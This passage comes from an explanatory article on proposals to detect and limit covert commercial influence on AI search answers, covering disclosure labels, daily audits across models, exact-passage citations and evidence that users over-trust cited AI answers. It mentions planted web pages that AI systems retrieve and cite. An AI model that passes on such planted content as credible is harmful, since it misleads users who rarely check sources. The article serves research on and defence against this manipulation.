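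Labels based on declared ties would flag a company that discloses its sponsorship but miss one that secretly pays for a Reddit comment. Wen, Zhang and colleagues warn that sellers who hide their motives can outperform those who advertise openly, and such labels could increase that advantage. They also propose demoting sources that conceal commercial influence, but a platform would first have to identify those sources.

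Audits are the most practical of their proposals. An outside group would ask several systems the same questions every day for two weeks, then weekly, and record the answers and citations. The researchers estimate that this would cost $50 to $300. In a small test, they rephrased 30 questions for seven OpenAI and Gemini models. On the Gemini models, every rephrasing changed the set of cited sites. Some of these changes would have happened without rephrasing, because repeating the same question can also change which sources are cited.

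Such an audit could detect a sudden rise in mentions of a brand, but it would not show whether the cause was retrieval, persuasion or training. Auditors would need to know which pages reached the model, and companies generally do not reveal this. Wen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers controlled access for testing and publish summary figures on which sites their systems can retrieve.

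### How often do users check?

Citations and labels protect only users who pay attention to them. Aral and colleagues cite a July 2025 Pew Research Center analysis of how Americans use Google, which found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. This is a correlation, and Google may show summaries more often for questions that need no further reading. Clicks are also a poor measure of checking, because someone may open a page to buy a product, or check a claim by running another search.

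Aral and colleagues describe experiments that give more direct reasons for concern. In two of them, people using an AI search tool finished tasks in about half the time and were about as accurate as those using ordinary search when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In another large experiment, adding references made people trust AI answers more even when the references were wrong or invented. A planted page that gets cited may therefore gain credibility with readers who never open it.

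Aral and colleagues propose linking each claim to the exact passage that supports it, and marking claims on which reputable sources disagree. Exact links would make checking quicker, but a user who followed one to a planted passage would find that it supported the claim. Marking disagreement would be more useful in that case, but only if the system had also retrieved a page that contradicted the planted one.
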